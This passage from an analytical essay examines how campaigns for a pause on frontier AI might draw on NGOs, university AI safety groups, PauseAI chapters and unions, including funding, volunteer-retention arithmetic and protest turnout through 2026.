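Established NGOs gave the academics of 2009 much of what they lacked when they took up the issue. It has been on the diplomatic calendar since 2014, and a network of lawyers and researchers prepares for each meeting. The campaign has also influenced the terms of the debate. Article 36 promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the ICRC was still using it in its November 2026 call for binding rules, which more than thirteen years of work have not yet produced.

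The campaign has not produced mass protest either. It held a rally in London when it started, but nothing like the marches of the 1980s. On its website, Stop Killer Robots asks people to sign a petition, contact politicians or join a youth network, and it invites organizations to become members. Human Rights Watch has researchers and donors, but no local branches whose members it could ask to march. In Hahrie Han's terms, the campaign does some mobilizing but little organizing, and Jane McAlevey would have called most of its work advocacy.

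The Dutch peace group is the most interesting case because its predecessor brought large crowds into the streets. Those marchers had parish groups behind them and missiles to oppose in their own country. Autonomous weapons gave Dutch churchgoers no comparable decision to protest against at home. A tradition of marching was apparently not enough to produce mass protest without a local target and active local groups.

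The NGOs were trying to persuade a few hundred diplomats and never tried to draw large crowds, so their experience doesn't refute the idea that adoption by established organizations raises turnout. It does show that a campaign can sign up hundreds of organizations without gaining any marchers.

### Would an AI pause pass the same test?

A pause on frontier AI resembles the early proposal on autonomous weapons in that organizations supporting either one have to act on the word of technical experts, before the worst harm has happened. The pause does better than that proposal on some of the six questions and worse on others.

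On harm, the autonomous weapons campaign is an encouraging precedent for pause advocates, since NGOs adopted the issue without a confirmed victim. But they could picture the victims as civilians killed in an attack, like those they already tried to protect. NGOs have never documented anything like human extinction. Scams and deepfakes have real victims, but they come from AI systems that a pause would leave in use, so an organization moved by those victims might reasonably ask for better rules on existing products instead. Responsibility is easier to establish, because a handful of named companies build frontier AI.

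The two demands differ most in the remedy they seek. Human Rights Watch could appeal to laws that already limit how armies may kill, and it could take its proposal to a treaty body that had banned one weapon in advance. No comparable law limits how capable an AI system may be, and no treaty forum exists for negotiating a halt. Autonomous weapons also have a single purpose, so governments can prohibit them and keep civilian robots. The next frontier model might help design medicines as well as cyberattacks, and a pause would delay both. Campaigners would have to persuade an NGO that a pause is worth the lost benefits. The landmine campaign never had to make that argument, because banning mines did not mean giving up hospitals or schools.

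A pause can also be pursued through a national legislature. In the United States, organizations can endorse the Sanders and Casar bill, which Congress could pass. This makes a pause a considerably more practical demand for a national union or consumer group than for an international NGO.

A pause is hard to place within an established NGO because AI touches so many fields. Human Rights Watch could assign autonomous weapons to its arms division. A pause might belong to the staff who work on labor, privacy, consumer protection or security, and each group could decide that it belongs to another. An NGO can also take up only the part of the AI problem that matches its work. Disarmament groups have done this with weapons, and they can oppose a machine that chooses its own targets without taking a view on whether OpenAI should train a larger model.

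Pause campaigners can call on better-known experts than the four academics could in 2009, because Yoshua Bengio and other prominent scientists signed the 2023 pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, which published that letter and also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, could connect them with disarmament NGOs. Its founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, publicly criticized the Geneva outcome alongside the disarmament groups. Trust built in one campaign could help in the other, although disarmament NGOs may be wary of adding a difficult new demand to one that most governments already support.

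No organization has yet led other NGOs to take up an AI pause, as Human Rights Watch did with autonomous weapons. The advocacy groups and the nurses' union behind the October walkout come from several fields. A climate group's decision may sway other climate groups, but a consumer organization has little reason to follow it. If NGOs care about one another's choices as much as the focus groups suggest, the lack of a gatekeeper is a serious obstacle, though a single organization's decision could remove it, as happened in 2012.

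Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but the governments that matter most are unlikely to welcome a treaty. Russia and the United States would not even agree to negotiate binding limits on autonomous weapons. The landmine campaign won a treaty without them, but pause campaigners could not easily do the same, because a treaty among countries such as Austria and Mexico would leave nearly every frontier developer free to continue. An American law would bind several of the leading companies. Pause campaigners therefore depend more on American voters than disarmament campaigners did, and have more to gain from organizations that can mobilize those voters.

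## The 2020s: university AI safety groups as routes into research

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, has something like the local branches that disarmament NGOs lacked. Nearly 100 universities have a student group that meets to discuss the subject, and a pause campaigner would not have to explain to these students why people are worried. Yet although several of the 22 partners Irreplaceable listed for its October walkout were youth organizations, none was a university AI safety group. Most of these groups exist to turn students into researchers and policy staff.

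### A year in a typical group

The year starts with an introductory fellowship, a reading group that students apply to join. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative runs one on technical research and one on policy each semester. The year before, according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, its fellows met in groups of six to eight for ninety minutes a week over six weeks, and worked through a syllabus distilled from a course by the training nonprofit BlueDot Impact. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) promises dinner and no work outside the meetings in its advertisement for the *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*.

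Georgia Tech's intake for 2025–26 was as follows:

| Fellowship | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 |

The group accepted a third of its applicants in the autumn, because it had no capacity for more, and three-quarters in the spring. About 85% of members in the policy cohorts stayed to the end, compared with about half in the technical cohorts.

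Students who finish can go on to harder work, though many drop out of that too. About 40 people joined self-study groups in research engineering, but only two of them still work with the organization. It has since replaced the groups with workshops of two or three hours. The organizers also mentored six research projects and expect two to produce something publishable. The organization held eight talks during the year, and the median in-person audience in the spring was about 45.

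The last step is a paid fellowship or a job. The group has 50 to 100 active members, and more than 15 members have reached this step since its previous update. They went to research training programmes such as MATS, to METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and to Anthropic, as well as to a think tank and the Georgia House of Representatives.

Other groups are similarly small. Yale's AI safety group admitted 25 students to its fellowship in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Yale students explore AI through clubs and fellowships*, while a more general AI club there had about 400 people on its mailing list.

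### Who pays, and what they count

Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It used to fund student organizers directly, but in July 2025 it closed that programme and handed most university AI safety groups over to Kairos, a nonprofit founded a year earlier to bring more talented people into the field. Kairos' Pathfinder programme offers groups mentors as well as money. According to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, a group that isn't a legal entity gets a card with a spending cap instead of a grant.

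In its first year Kairos gave out more than $1.4 million, which would average about $14,000 per group across nearly 100 groups. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its programmes for two years. Pathfinder has already grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100.

In *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026), Kairos openly tells organizers that the programme will help them prepare "themselves and their group members for careers in the field". Another form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, asks experienced organizers for their goals, a budget and the activities they want funded. The listed activities include guest speakers, reading groups, pizza and computing power, but not petition drives, which would have to go under "Other". Kairos also asks whether it may pass applicants' details to organizations that are recruiting, and applicants can refuse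 without harming their chances.

The form has no question about how many members a group has or how many of them have found jobs, though Kairos may ask for such figures after a group has spent its money. For its own results, Kairos publishes the number of people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after going through any of its programmes, which is about 80. Other grantees in the field report similar results. The organizers of a training camp in South Africa, which isn't a university group, told donors on the funding site Manifund that a third of its 24 participants had applied for entry-level positions and that some had founded student groups at two universities.

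These numbers reflect an assumption that Kairos calls "heavy-tailed returns to talent", meaning that a few people will do most of the valuable work. A student organizer with five free hours a week could spend them on long conversations with five promising classmates, one of whom might end up at METR, or on signing up 300 people who would come to a rally. Only the conversations would add to the total Kairos publishes.

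Many organizers would make the same choice without a funder. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative advises groups with little money to prefer "fewer motivated people rather than many uninterested members". *AI Safety University Organizing*, an older guide that draws on 13 groups, reports a poll in which every organizer who voted favored selective membership, members-only events and removing inactive members. But they voted nine to three against choosing fellows for talent over motivation, so they weren't simply looking for the best programmers.

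### How earlier student protesters differed

Almost any student could join the sit-ins of 1960. Those who went on to form the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) shared a grievance over the segregation they faced whenever they went shopping, and the lunch counter was a short walk from campus. The campus climate groups of the 2010s had a less personal grievance but an even closer target, since they wanted their own universities to sell shares in fossil fuel companies. Trustees had the power to agree, and students could press them by holding sit-ins outside the president's office.

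AI safety groups differ on all these points. Applicants must pass a selection process, and members share a worry about the future. Some members would like to work for the San Francisco company that is their most obvious target for protest.

A small, selective group can still protest. SNCC soon became a small staff of full-time organizers on subsistence pay. They spent their days persuading local people to act together, whereas the leaders of an AI safety group help individuals advance their careers.

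The groups guide students into research using methods similar to those of the active chapters Hahrie Han studied. The Georgia Tech group pairs new organizers with experienced ones for regular talks and tries to end every event by telling members what to do next. The organizers in the older guide all wanted frequent social events. If such a group decided to campaign, it would already know how to develop leaders.

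Students at technical universities are willing to march. In freezing weather in January 2026, more than 100 people from MIT walked to a Boston rally against the immigration agency ICE, according to The Tech's *MIT community rallies behind Boston “ICE Out Everywhere” protest* (2026). That is several times as many as stood outside OpenAI's office in October.

### The case for training researchers

Supporters of the research model argue that few people know how to test whether a frontier model is dangerous, and that marches cannot train more of them. A pause would need these experts too, to judge when companies have met the conditions for starting again.

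Kairos has become less worried about the usual objection, that training takes too long. It once expected the participants it considers most promising to need one to three years before they did useful work, and now estimates five to nine months.

Supporters also value credibility. Organizers in the older guide worried that bad press, or an alliance with a club known for sloppy thinking, could damage their reputation. Harvard's AISST and MIT AI Alignment have held joint workshops where students met researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic (AISST, *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*). At Georgia Tech, more than six faculty members have promised to contribute to a research center for AI safety. Lawmakers may also listen more readily to visitors with technical training. In 2026, students and postdocs from MIT's Science Policy Initiative met staff from more than 60 congressional offices,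 with AI safety among their topics (MIT News, *Connecting research to policy on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

Some members also fear that protesting will hurt their job prospects. A student who has applied to Anthropic may not want to appear in a newspaper photograph of a protest outside its headquarters. The fear is reasonable but hard to check, because employers rarely explain why they turned someone down. It should matter less to students who want to work in a legislature or for a campaign group.

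### The critics' case, and what members go on to do

On December 2, 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) used the strike to point out a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. University groups are easy to criticize on these grounds, because a reading group and a fellowship application look like a mild response if students think AI could kill everyone within a few years.

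Kairos reports that people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. These are drastic steps for the people taking them, but changing careers puts no direct pressure on a company or a government.

A better criticism is that the research model wastes supporters. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its research mentoring programme, and expected to accept well over 500. Many of the others may be poor candidates for research, but people can visit a congressman without knowing machine learning. Even among students who got into Georgia Tech's fellowship in the earlier year, fewer than 20% became engaged members. The organizers say there is no "obvious next thing" for graduates who can't yet win a place at a programme like MATS, and they wonder whether this gap is a useful test of initiative. It may be useful for choosing researchers,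 but a campaign would lose potential supporters if people spent six weeks learning about the danger and then had nothing to do.

Pause campaigners can also object that some members of the Georgia Tech group have gone to Anthropic and Meta, which build the systems that a pause would halt. The group would answer that these members went there to make those systems safer.

The evidence on careers is limited. Kairos used an AI agent to find past participants working full-time in AI safety, then checked the results by hand. It counted 80, which it calls a conservative total, and believes many of them got their jobs mainly because of its programmes. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many of these ambitious people would have entered the field anyway. The published totals also leave out anyone who took a job outside the field but writes to a senator every month.

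The groups could supply a small but not negligible number of marchers. If each of the nearly 100 groups had as many active members as Georgia Tech's, they would have 5,000 to 10,000 in total. The true number is probably well below that, since Georgia Tech's group is unusually successful, but 1,000 members would match the turnout at the largest AI pause rally on record.

### MIT students learn to organize

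The clearest move toward campaigning has come at MIT through a separate organization, Radius, an ethics programme that former Manhattan Project physicists started during the Vietnam War and that later worked for nuclear disarmament. Marx (2026), in *Questioning Dangerous Technologies at MIT*, reports that many of the students now organizing through Radius also work with MIT AI Alignment. They have supported a proposed state law on AI and joined the October walkout.

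At Radius's first event in September, a doctoral student named Alice Cai asked who was scared about AI safety, and all of the roughly fifty students raised their hands. Three years earlier, hardly anyone in a crowd of a hundred at an AI symposium had admitted to any concerns. The different audiences may explain some of the change, since people who come to an ethics programme are more likely to worry than people who come to a symposium. Marx also had a member of the group write the account, so it is a friendly one.

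The invitation to an October workshop, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), asked people to help organize the walkout and asked whether they might take a leading role in a lasting "action network", which is organizing in Han's sense. The workshop was about labor, democracy and inequality, subjects likely to interest students who would never apply for a fellowship in technical research. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported before the Boston rally that organizers expected students from MIT, Harvard and five other institutions.

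Individual students at MIT took up the freeze, but nothing in Marx's account suggests that MIT AI Alignment did. This may suit everyone, since the research group keeps its reputation and students who belong to both connect it to the freeze campaign. Elsewhere, people have moved toward conventional politics, and Kairos mentions people from its programmes canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety.

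### What other student bodies could commit

Student governments have so far treated AI as a matter of campus rules. American University's student government passed its first resolution on AI in April 2026, asking for course listings to show how much AI use each course allows (The Eagle, *Student Government urges administration for AI transparency in course selection*, 2026). At Colorado State, students asked for a university-wide policy in *Resolution 5543* (2026). Administrators decide whether such requests take effect. The Cornell Daily Sun's *As Student Assembly Resolutions Sit in Limbo, Kotlikoff Justifies Delays* (2026) found that Cornell's president had approved none of the resolutions the Student Assembly had passed that academic year.

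A resolution addressed to Congress would not need a university president's approval. In 2024, the University of Rochester's student senate joined 26 others in New York in asking for changes to a state bill on suicide prevention and then its passage. One student government and one senior at Stony Brook had organized them all, according to Campus Times' *SA passes resolution supporting amendment, passage of New York State Suicide Prevention* (2024). A pause campaigner could try the same with the Sanders and Casar bill. Each vote would bring an endorsement and perhaps an email to every student, but it would bring few people to a march.

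A local target might bring in more people. California State University has a three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI, and students at its San Diego campus have protested to have it canceled (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). As with fossil fuel divestment, the university can grant this demand by itself. Students who win might go on to campaign for a pause, or they might feel they are finished.

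Graduate student unions can strike, which student governments cannot. Harvard's was in the second week of a strike in November 2026, as Gibson and Weiss (2026) reported in *Cancellations, Disruptions as Harvard Graduate Student Strike Enters Second Week*. Graduate students also have their own reason to worry about AI. In *How (Not) to Meet the AI Moment*, a reply to a Harvard physics professor, Harvard doctoral student Fernandez del Castillo (2026) objects to treating graduate students as labor that a language model can replace for less. A union could bargain over that, but it would find it much harder to ask members to give up pay for a pause that Harvard has no power to grant. It is therefore more likely to lend experienced organizers to pause protests than to strike.

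Campus chapters of national groups could probably supply people soonest. The Campus Climate Network, the Sunrise Movement and Voters of Tomorrow were all partners in the walkout, so their chapters have national approval to join. A chapter would still have to persuade members who signed up to work on the climate or on voting, but it could offer students who know each other and have run a protest before. That experience has become more useful since many colleges restricted when, where and how students may protest after the Gaza encampments of 2024. A chapter that has held a few rallies will usually know which dean to contact about these rules. *2 Years After Encampments, Colleges Revisit Protest Policies* reports that some colleges are now loosening them and others are tightening them (Whitford, 2026).

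## 2023–2026: PauseAI and similar groups build their own chapters

PauseAI's chapters consist of people who joined because of AI, unlike the students the Sunrise Movement can send to an AI protest, who joined to campaign on the climate. With its own chapters, PauseAI does not have to persuade a bishop or a union executive to support it. But it has to find, train and keep every member itself, and it has had very little money for this.

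### From a Discord server to a federation

PauseAI began in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, recruited the first members through Discord, an online chat service, and a handful of people came to the first protest that month. Volunteers in other countries, most of them new to organizing, then started their own groups. They often began alone, by handing out flyers or writing to politicians.

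The fullest history is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI's British branch, and Maxime Fournes, who runs the international organization. They wrote it around June 2026 to ask for donations, which gave them reason to dwell on successes, but they also mention groups that folded and a team retreat that achieved little.

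PauseAI held its first training conference, PauseCon, in London in June 2025 for about 60 volunteers. In February 2026 about 80 people from 15 countries attended another in Brussels, and within weeks some of them founded a Belgian chapter. By the middle of the year PauseAI had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer.

Until late 2025, around twenty people led PauseAI, and different people attended each meeting. A small paid team then took over, reporting to a board that includes Meindertsma. Fournes, a former AI engineer who had spent two years building PauseAI France without pay, became chief executive. Most national groups still depend on volunteers.

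### What a chapter may decide

PauseAI (2026) adopted a charter in March that distinguishes local groups from chapters. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country. It needs approval from the national chapter's lead or the global organizing director to use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A chapter has shown that it can run long campaigns and hold a core team together, so it gets more support and responsibility.

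National groups run their own events, lobby their own politicians and raise at least some of their own money. PauseAI gives them flyers, sign-up systems, coaching and small grants, and expects them to adapt its global strategy to their own countries. The German chapter decided on its own to publish a statement calling for limits on AI, and 152 professors signed it. The French chapter asked candidates in municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety.

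A chapter may not contradict PauseAI's shared mission, values and public positions, and must refer important press requests to the global communications director. The global body can withdraw the right to use the PauseAI name. In mid-2026 it was also arranging to control the websites and social media accounts that chapters rely on. Da Rui and Fournes want these powers partly to prevent demand drift, in which a movement's demand changes as new partners bring their own concerns.

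A PauseAI chapter can call a protest as quickly as a Baptist pastor in Montgomery could commit his church, as long as the protest is for a pause. But if a union offered to march for something weaker, a chapter that agreed to the weaker demand to win the union's support might lose the right to use the PauseAI name.

### PauseAI US

PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own staff, and it works with the other chapters only informally. Holly Elmore, a biologist by training, founded and runs it. In 2023 she organized protests against Meta's release of its language models and ahead of the British government's AI summit, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*.

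The organization had three employees in mid-2026. The volunteer listing *Local Group Leader* shows groups in 20 American cities, though it is an AI-generated summary and may contain errors. Leaders work 5 to 15 hours a week without pay. They recruit volunteers, collect petition signatures, meet officials and get to know local activist groups. With one leader in each city, they would work a total of 100 to 300 hours a week, about as much as three to seven full-time employees.

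In April 2026 PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington. Volunteers attended lobbying workshops, visited the offices of their own representatives and senators, and demonstrated outside the Capitol. By the summer the group's priority was to send volunteers to congressional offices in their home districts. The volunteers are amateurs, but the legislators they visit at least know that these constituents can vote for or against them.

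PauseAI US and the global PauseAI are linked by their shared name, whatever their legal status. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes' post accused Elmore of personally attacking people in AI safety on social media. The commenter would not donate to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to the global body while it kept the same name and did not fully describe how closely the two were once linked. A member of Elmore's staff defended her, saying that people who join AI companies should hear that the work is morally wrong.

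### Money, and what happened after October

PauseAI ran a network in more than 15 countries for three years on less than $600,000, or under $200,000 a year. The Future of Life Institute spent $17 million in 2024, and Fournes puts ControlAI's budget at about ten times PauseAI's. Even university AI safety groups have had more, since Kairos in its first year gave out over twice PauseAI's three-year total.

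Da Rui and Fournes warned that the money would run out in October 2026. They wanted $300,000 a year to keep the executive team and two conferences going, or $1 million to hire more organizers and pay for new chapters. Fournes then reported a donation that should make the money last until roughly December. If no more came, he said, PauseAI would go back to relying on volunteers.

The British branch's funding was less secure. It cost about £100,000 a year, and the global body could pay for it only until the end of June.

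PauseAI stayed open past October and held the rally on November 21 that reportedly drew about 1,000 people. The rally came before the extra two months were up, and PauseAI does not appear to have said how much money it has left or how many staff it still pays. Four days later, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety and thought donations would be useful within weeks, not months. Vael Gates used to campaign full-time and was writing partly on such groups' behalf.

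The shortage of money limits how many people PauseAI can use. Da Rui and Fournes say newcomers arrive faster than the federation can take them in, although some chapters have room. If they are right, PauseAI is held back less by a lack of public worry than by its limited capacity to take people in.

### How one volunteer became a leader

When a new volunteer signs up on PauseAI's website or Discord, the onboarding team gets an automatic message, and someone from the team invites the volunteer to a one-on-one call. According to PauseAI, the caller asks the volunteer to do something with a local group, start a group where there isn't one, or join an international project team.

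One of the founders of PauseAI Australia, who works in IT automation, described their first attempts at advocacy in a comment on da Rui and Fournes' post. The volunteer joined around mid-2025 with no advocacy experience and took about six hours to write the first email to a politician. At the first meeting, a staffer said that AI was not the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it, and the volunteer went home "confused and demoralised".

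This person kept going and founded the Australian organization with three others. They have tried to give newcomers an easier start by sharing sample emails and comparing the replies. An experienced volunteer will also go with a newcomer to a first meeting, discuss it afterwards, or go in their place.

People can also drop out earlier, while waiting for a call, or just after it, if they hoped to help a group and learn that there isn't one nearby. Da Rui and Fournes write that a young group could also collapse, and sometimes did, when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. A chapter of one of the old federations Theda Skocpol studied had enough officers to lose one without much trouble.

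PauseAI Germany sends a full-time volunteer to a new city to help with flyers and online publicity and to plan the first event with the people there. The group then joins a monthly call with other groups. If its leader leaves, the national chapter steps in to keep it going.

Some volunteers commit very quickly. A software developer saw a PauseCon talk online in January 2026, joined the Discord server, went to Brussels in February and had quit his job to volunteer full-time by March. But these stories come from comments under fundraising posts, and people who gave up after one bad meeting do not write such comments, so the stories are weak evidence of how many volunteers stay.

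### The arithmetic of keeping people

PauseAI has not published what share of its volunteers are still active after a given time, and it probably could not have calculated this. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI had no way to track participation until 2026, when it ran its first campaign with Activoice, a tool for emailing politicians.

Retention figures from similar groups are patchy. Georgia Tech's AI safety group lost about half its technical fellows before their course ended and kept hardly anyone from its self-study groups. But those students came to learn, and campaigners might behave differently.

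There is better evidence about what makes people stay, including Hahrie Han's experiment with welcome messages. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that brought student volunteers to Mississippi to register black voters. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in that they had organized before and knew others who were going.

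Drop-out rates matter to a campaign because they limit how large it can grow. Suppose a group gains *r* active members each month and loses a share *d* of its active members. With *A* members, it loses *d* × *A* a month. It stops growing when losses equal gains, so its size settles at *A* = *r*/*d*. With 40 recruits a month and a 10% drop-out rate, that is 40/0.10, or 400 members.

The group could double its recruits to 80 or halve its drop-out rate to 5%. Either change would eventually bring it to 800 members, but one would take longer. In the table, each group starts with no members.

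| Active members after | 40 recruits, 10% leave | 80 recruits, 10% leave | 40 recruits, 5% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 287 | 574 | 368 |
| 2 years | 368 | 736 | 566 |
| 3 years | 391 | 782 | 674 |
| In the long run | 400 | 800 | 800 |

A group that needs a crowd within a year should therefore put recruitment first. Over a longer period, halving the drop-out rate adds as many members as doubling recruitment, without doubling the onboarding team's calls. If *d* is the monthly drop-out rate, the average member stays for 1/*d* months, so halving the rate from 10% to 5% lengthens the stay from 10 months to 20, long enough to learn how to run a meeting or lobby a politician.

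Retention matters more after a sudden rush of interest, like the one Pause AI UK had in September. If 10,000 people became active at once and nobody joined afterwards, a monthly drop-out rate of 5% would leave about 5,400 after a year. A rate of 10% would leave about 2,800, and 30% would leave fewer than 140.

PauseAI is also counting on members to recruit others. Da Rui and Fournes call this "recursive organising", in which each organizer trains the next ones. Suppose 40 people a month find a group by themselves and 10% of members leave each month. The group would level off at 400 members. If every 100 members also recruited five people a month, they would replace half of those who left, and the group would level off at 800. If the monthly drop-out rate also fell to 5%, recruits would replace everyone who left, and the group would grow by 40 a month until it ran short of people to ask.

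The drop-out rate in a real group is not constant. Newcomers probably leave much faster than people who have been members for a year, which is a reason to spend effort on their first few weeks.

PauseAI UK has given rough figures for its size but not for how many volunteers it loses. In early 2026, about 20 volunteers did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. The group has imagined reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers. If 10% of them dropped out each month, it would need 1,000 new active members a month to stay at that size, five times as many as were applying to the whole federation in mid-2026.

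### What counts as joining

PauseAI's free sign-up makes joining so easy that it is hard to tell who belongs. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune reported that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Members now sign a code of conduct, which helps define who is a member.

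PauseAI France has more than a hundred dues-paying members. Da Rui and Fournes call it the first chapter to support itself, with staff on its own payroll, and it started ten local groups in about six months. Dues would also give a chapter the retention figure that PauseAI lacks, because a treasurer can see who has stopped paying. But dues presumably put some people off, and a member can pay every month without ever coming to a meeting.

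The pledge to march in Washington is a much lighter commitment. Nobody has to do anything until it reaches its target, so the organizers cannot know how many of the early pledgers would still come.

ControlAI is more centralized than PauseAI. Paid staff run its briefings and letter-writing, so it doesn't need a volunteer leader in each town, and it loses little when a supporter stops writing. Fournes calls building a list of signers or newsletter subscribers "shallower" than what PauseAI does, though he says he doesn't mean it as an insult. The two groups are allies, but they appeal to some of the same donors. ControlAI has won over more than 110 British lawmakers, and PauseAI has reportedly drawn about 1,000 people to a rally. It is unclear which matters more for a pause.

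In *Memo*, posted on November 24, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) proposes Firebell, a group that would do little except recruit. People would join by endorsing a statement that AI is a dire threat to humanity and an emergency. Members would then "make noise" by spreading the word and bringing in more members. They could talk to relatives at Thanksgiving, write to friends, wear bell earrings, or ring real bells across a city at eight every evening. They would also have a private forum and could vote on one another's ideas.

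Firebell tries to turn every member into a recruiter, which is the quickest way to grow if it works. A neighbour who hears bells every night may well ask about them. Grace was also considering leaderboards for the members who bring in the most people, but these would reward recruiting someone who leaves after a week as much as recruiting someone who stays. The statement is about danger, so a pause campaign could not learn from a long list of members how many of them want a pause. Firebell was still a draft, and Grace was asking readers whether they would join.

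### From under 50 to about 300 in London

As of early 2025, PauseAI UK had never drawn 50 people to a protest. In February 2026, about 300 marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in London. PauseAI UK organized that march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already causes.

The branch says its protests have doubled in size about every seven months, but calls this estimate very rough. It rests on a handful of protests, including one in February 2025 that was unusually small because the main organizer had been busy. Moving crowds are also hard to count, and Pull the Plug put the February 2026 turnout at 500 rather than 300. PauseAI and Pull the Plug were about equally represented, so PauseAI's share of the 300 may have been nearer 150, which would be a threefold rise in a year rather than a sixfold one.

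If protests had kept doubling in size every seven months, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to 700 or 800 by late November. PauseAI's November rally reportedly drew about 1,000. Growth may have sped up, but the September news about AI agents and extinction, which PauseAI could not have arranged, may also have raised turnout.

The organizer thinks turnout has always depended heavily on how much work went into a protest. One method is to hold a conference or talk first, since people sign up for those more readily, and then invite the audience to march. This supports the idea that pause protest lacks organization more than it lacks worried people. However, organizers may also work harder when they already expect a crowd.

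The alliance with Pull the Plug let each group keep its own views. The organizers agreed beforehand that the march would officially call for a pause, and speakers talked about whatever worried them. One marcher, commenting under da Rui and Fournes' post, liked this arrangement but complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned human extinction.

After the march, people sat at tables of about eight to compare their concerns, and one person from each table reported back. Da Rui and Fournes write that those who had come because of present-day harms arrived at the demand for a pause "of their own accord". The same marcher denied this, saying that people listed their worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the pause had been the agreed demand all along. The marcher gives more detail and otherwise supports PauseAI, so this version is probably closer to what happened.

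Even so, the alliance may have roughly doubled the crowd. Pull the Plug was itself a new campaign group, and it brought people who were already upset about AI. A union branch or a parish would have to bring people who had given AI little thought.

### Approaching unions, churches and associations

In its guide for local organizers, PauseAI suggests seeking help from AI safety discussion groups, environmental groups, labor organizations and local chapters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. The list is not meant to be complete, but the omission of churches is odd for a campaign that hopes to repeat what the Freeze did.

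The guide's sample message, written for a climate group, compares AI companies to fossil fuel companies, mentions the energy that AI training uses, and ends with a request to send PauseAI's details to the group's volunteers. Later the organizer might ask to speak at one of the group's meetings. The advice for a talk to a labor group is to say more about automation and lost jobs, and to finish by inviting people to PauseAI's next meeting.

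This is sensible advice for finding volunteers, but it differs from bloc recruitment. If a PauseAI organizer speaks to 60 union members and three come to the next meeting, PauseAI has gained three volunteers, but the union has made no decision and has not committed its newsletter, its hall or the other 57 members. The organizer may even have drawn three active members away from the union, which its officers might not welcome.

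The guide advises groups to build alliances and to appoint a "coalition builder", who speaks at other groups' meetings and recruits their members for events. The best reported result comes from France, where in 2026 PauseAI France ran a campaign about jobs, held demonstrations in three cities at once and brought in six partner organizations. Da Rui and Fournes do not name the partners or say how many people came, so it is unclear whether any partner asked its members to attend.

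PauseAI also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Those organizations have the members PauseAI lacks. But signing the declaration does not commit them to a pause, and there is no sign that it has brought teachers or churchgoers to a PauseAI march.

Freeze campaigners in the 1980s would probably have used the union talk to find the one or two people in the room who already agreed and help them put a resolution to the next branch meeting. PauseAI could start by asking the 200 people who apply each month which unions, churches and associations they belong to.

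## 2023–2026: what unions ask for on AI

A PauseAI volunteer's union may already have a policy on AI, but the policy probably covers how employers use AI, not what OpenAI or Anthropic builds next. A few American unions have gone further, mostly by supporting a moratorium on new data centres, which AI companies need to train and run their models.

### Contracts, bargaining rights and laws

The Writers Guild of America struck the Hollywood studios in May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared. It wanted a contract that barred AI from writing or rewriting scripts and barred anyone from training AI on its members' work. The studios first offered annual meetings about technology. After 148 days, the writers won most of what they wanted on scripts. Under the contract, studios cannot count AI output as a writer's work or make writers use AI, and they must tell writers when material they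 give them is AI-generated. The contract only preserved the guild's right to object to AI training. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, struck that July and won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas of performers.

The writers did not win the ban on training, which was the only demand that would have limited how companies develop AI. The studios could not have granted it in full, because technology companies were already training models on text from across the internet.

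Limits on AI have since become an ordinary part of contract disputes. When New York Times journalists rallied in May 2026, they asked for AI protections along with affordable health care, hybrid work and higher pay, according to *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026). Disputes can continue after a union wins such protections. Nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx won protections against automation after a strike early in 2026. Within months the hospital laid off 12 veteran nurses and replaced them with AI software, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026). A nurse on the union's executive committee said this violated the contract. This account comes from people planning a protest, and the hospital may describe the layoffs differently.

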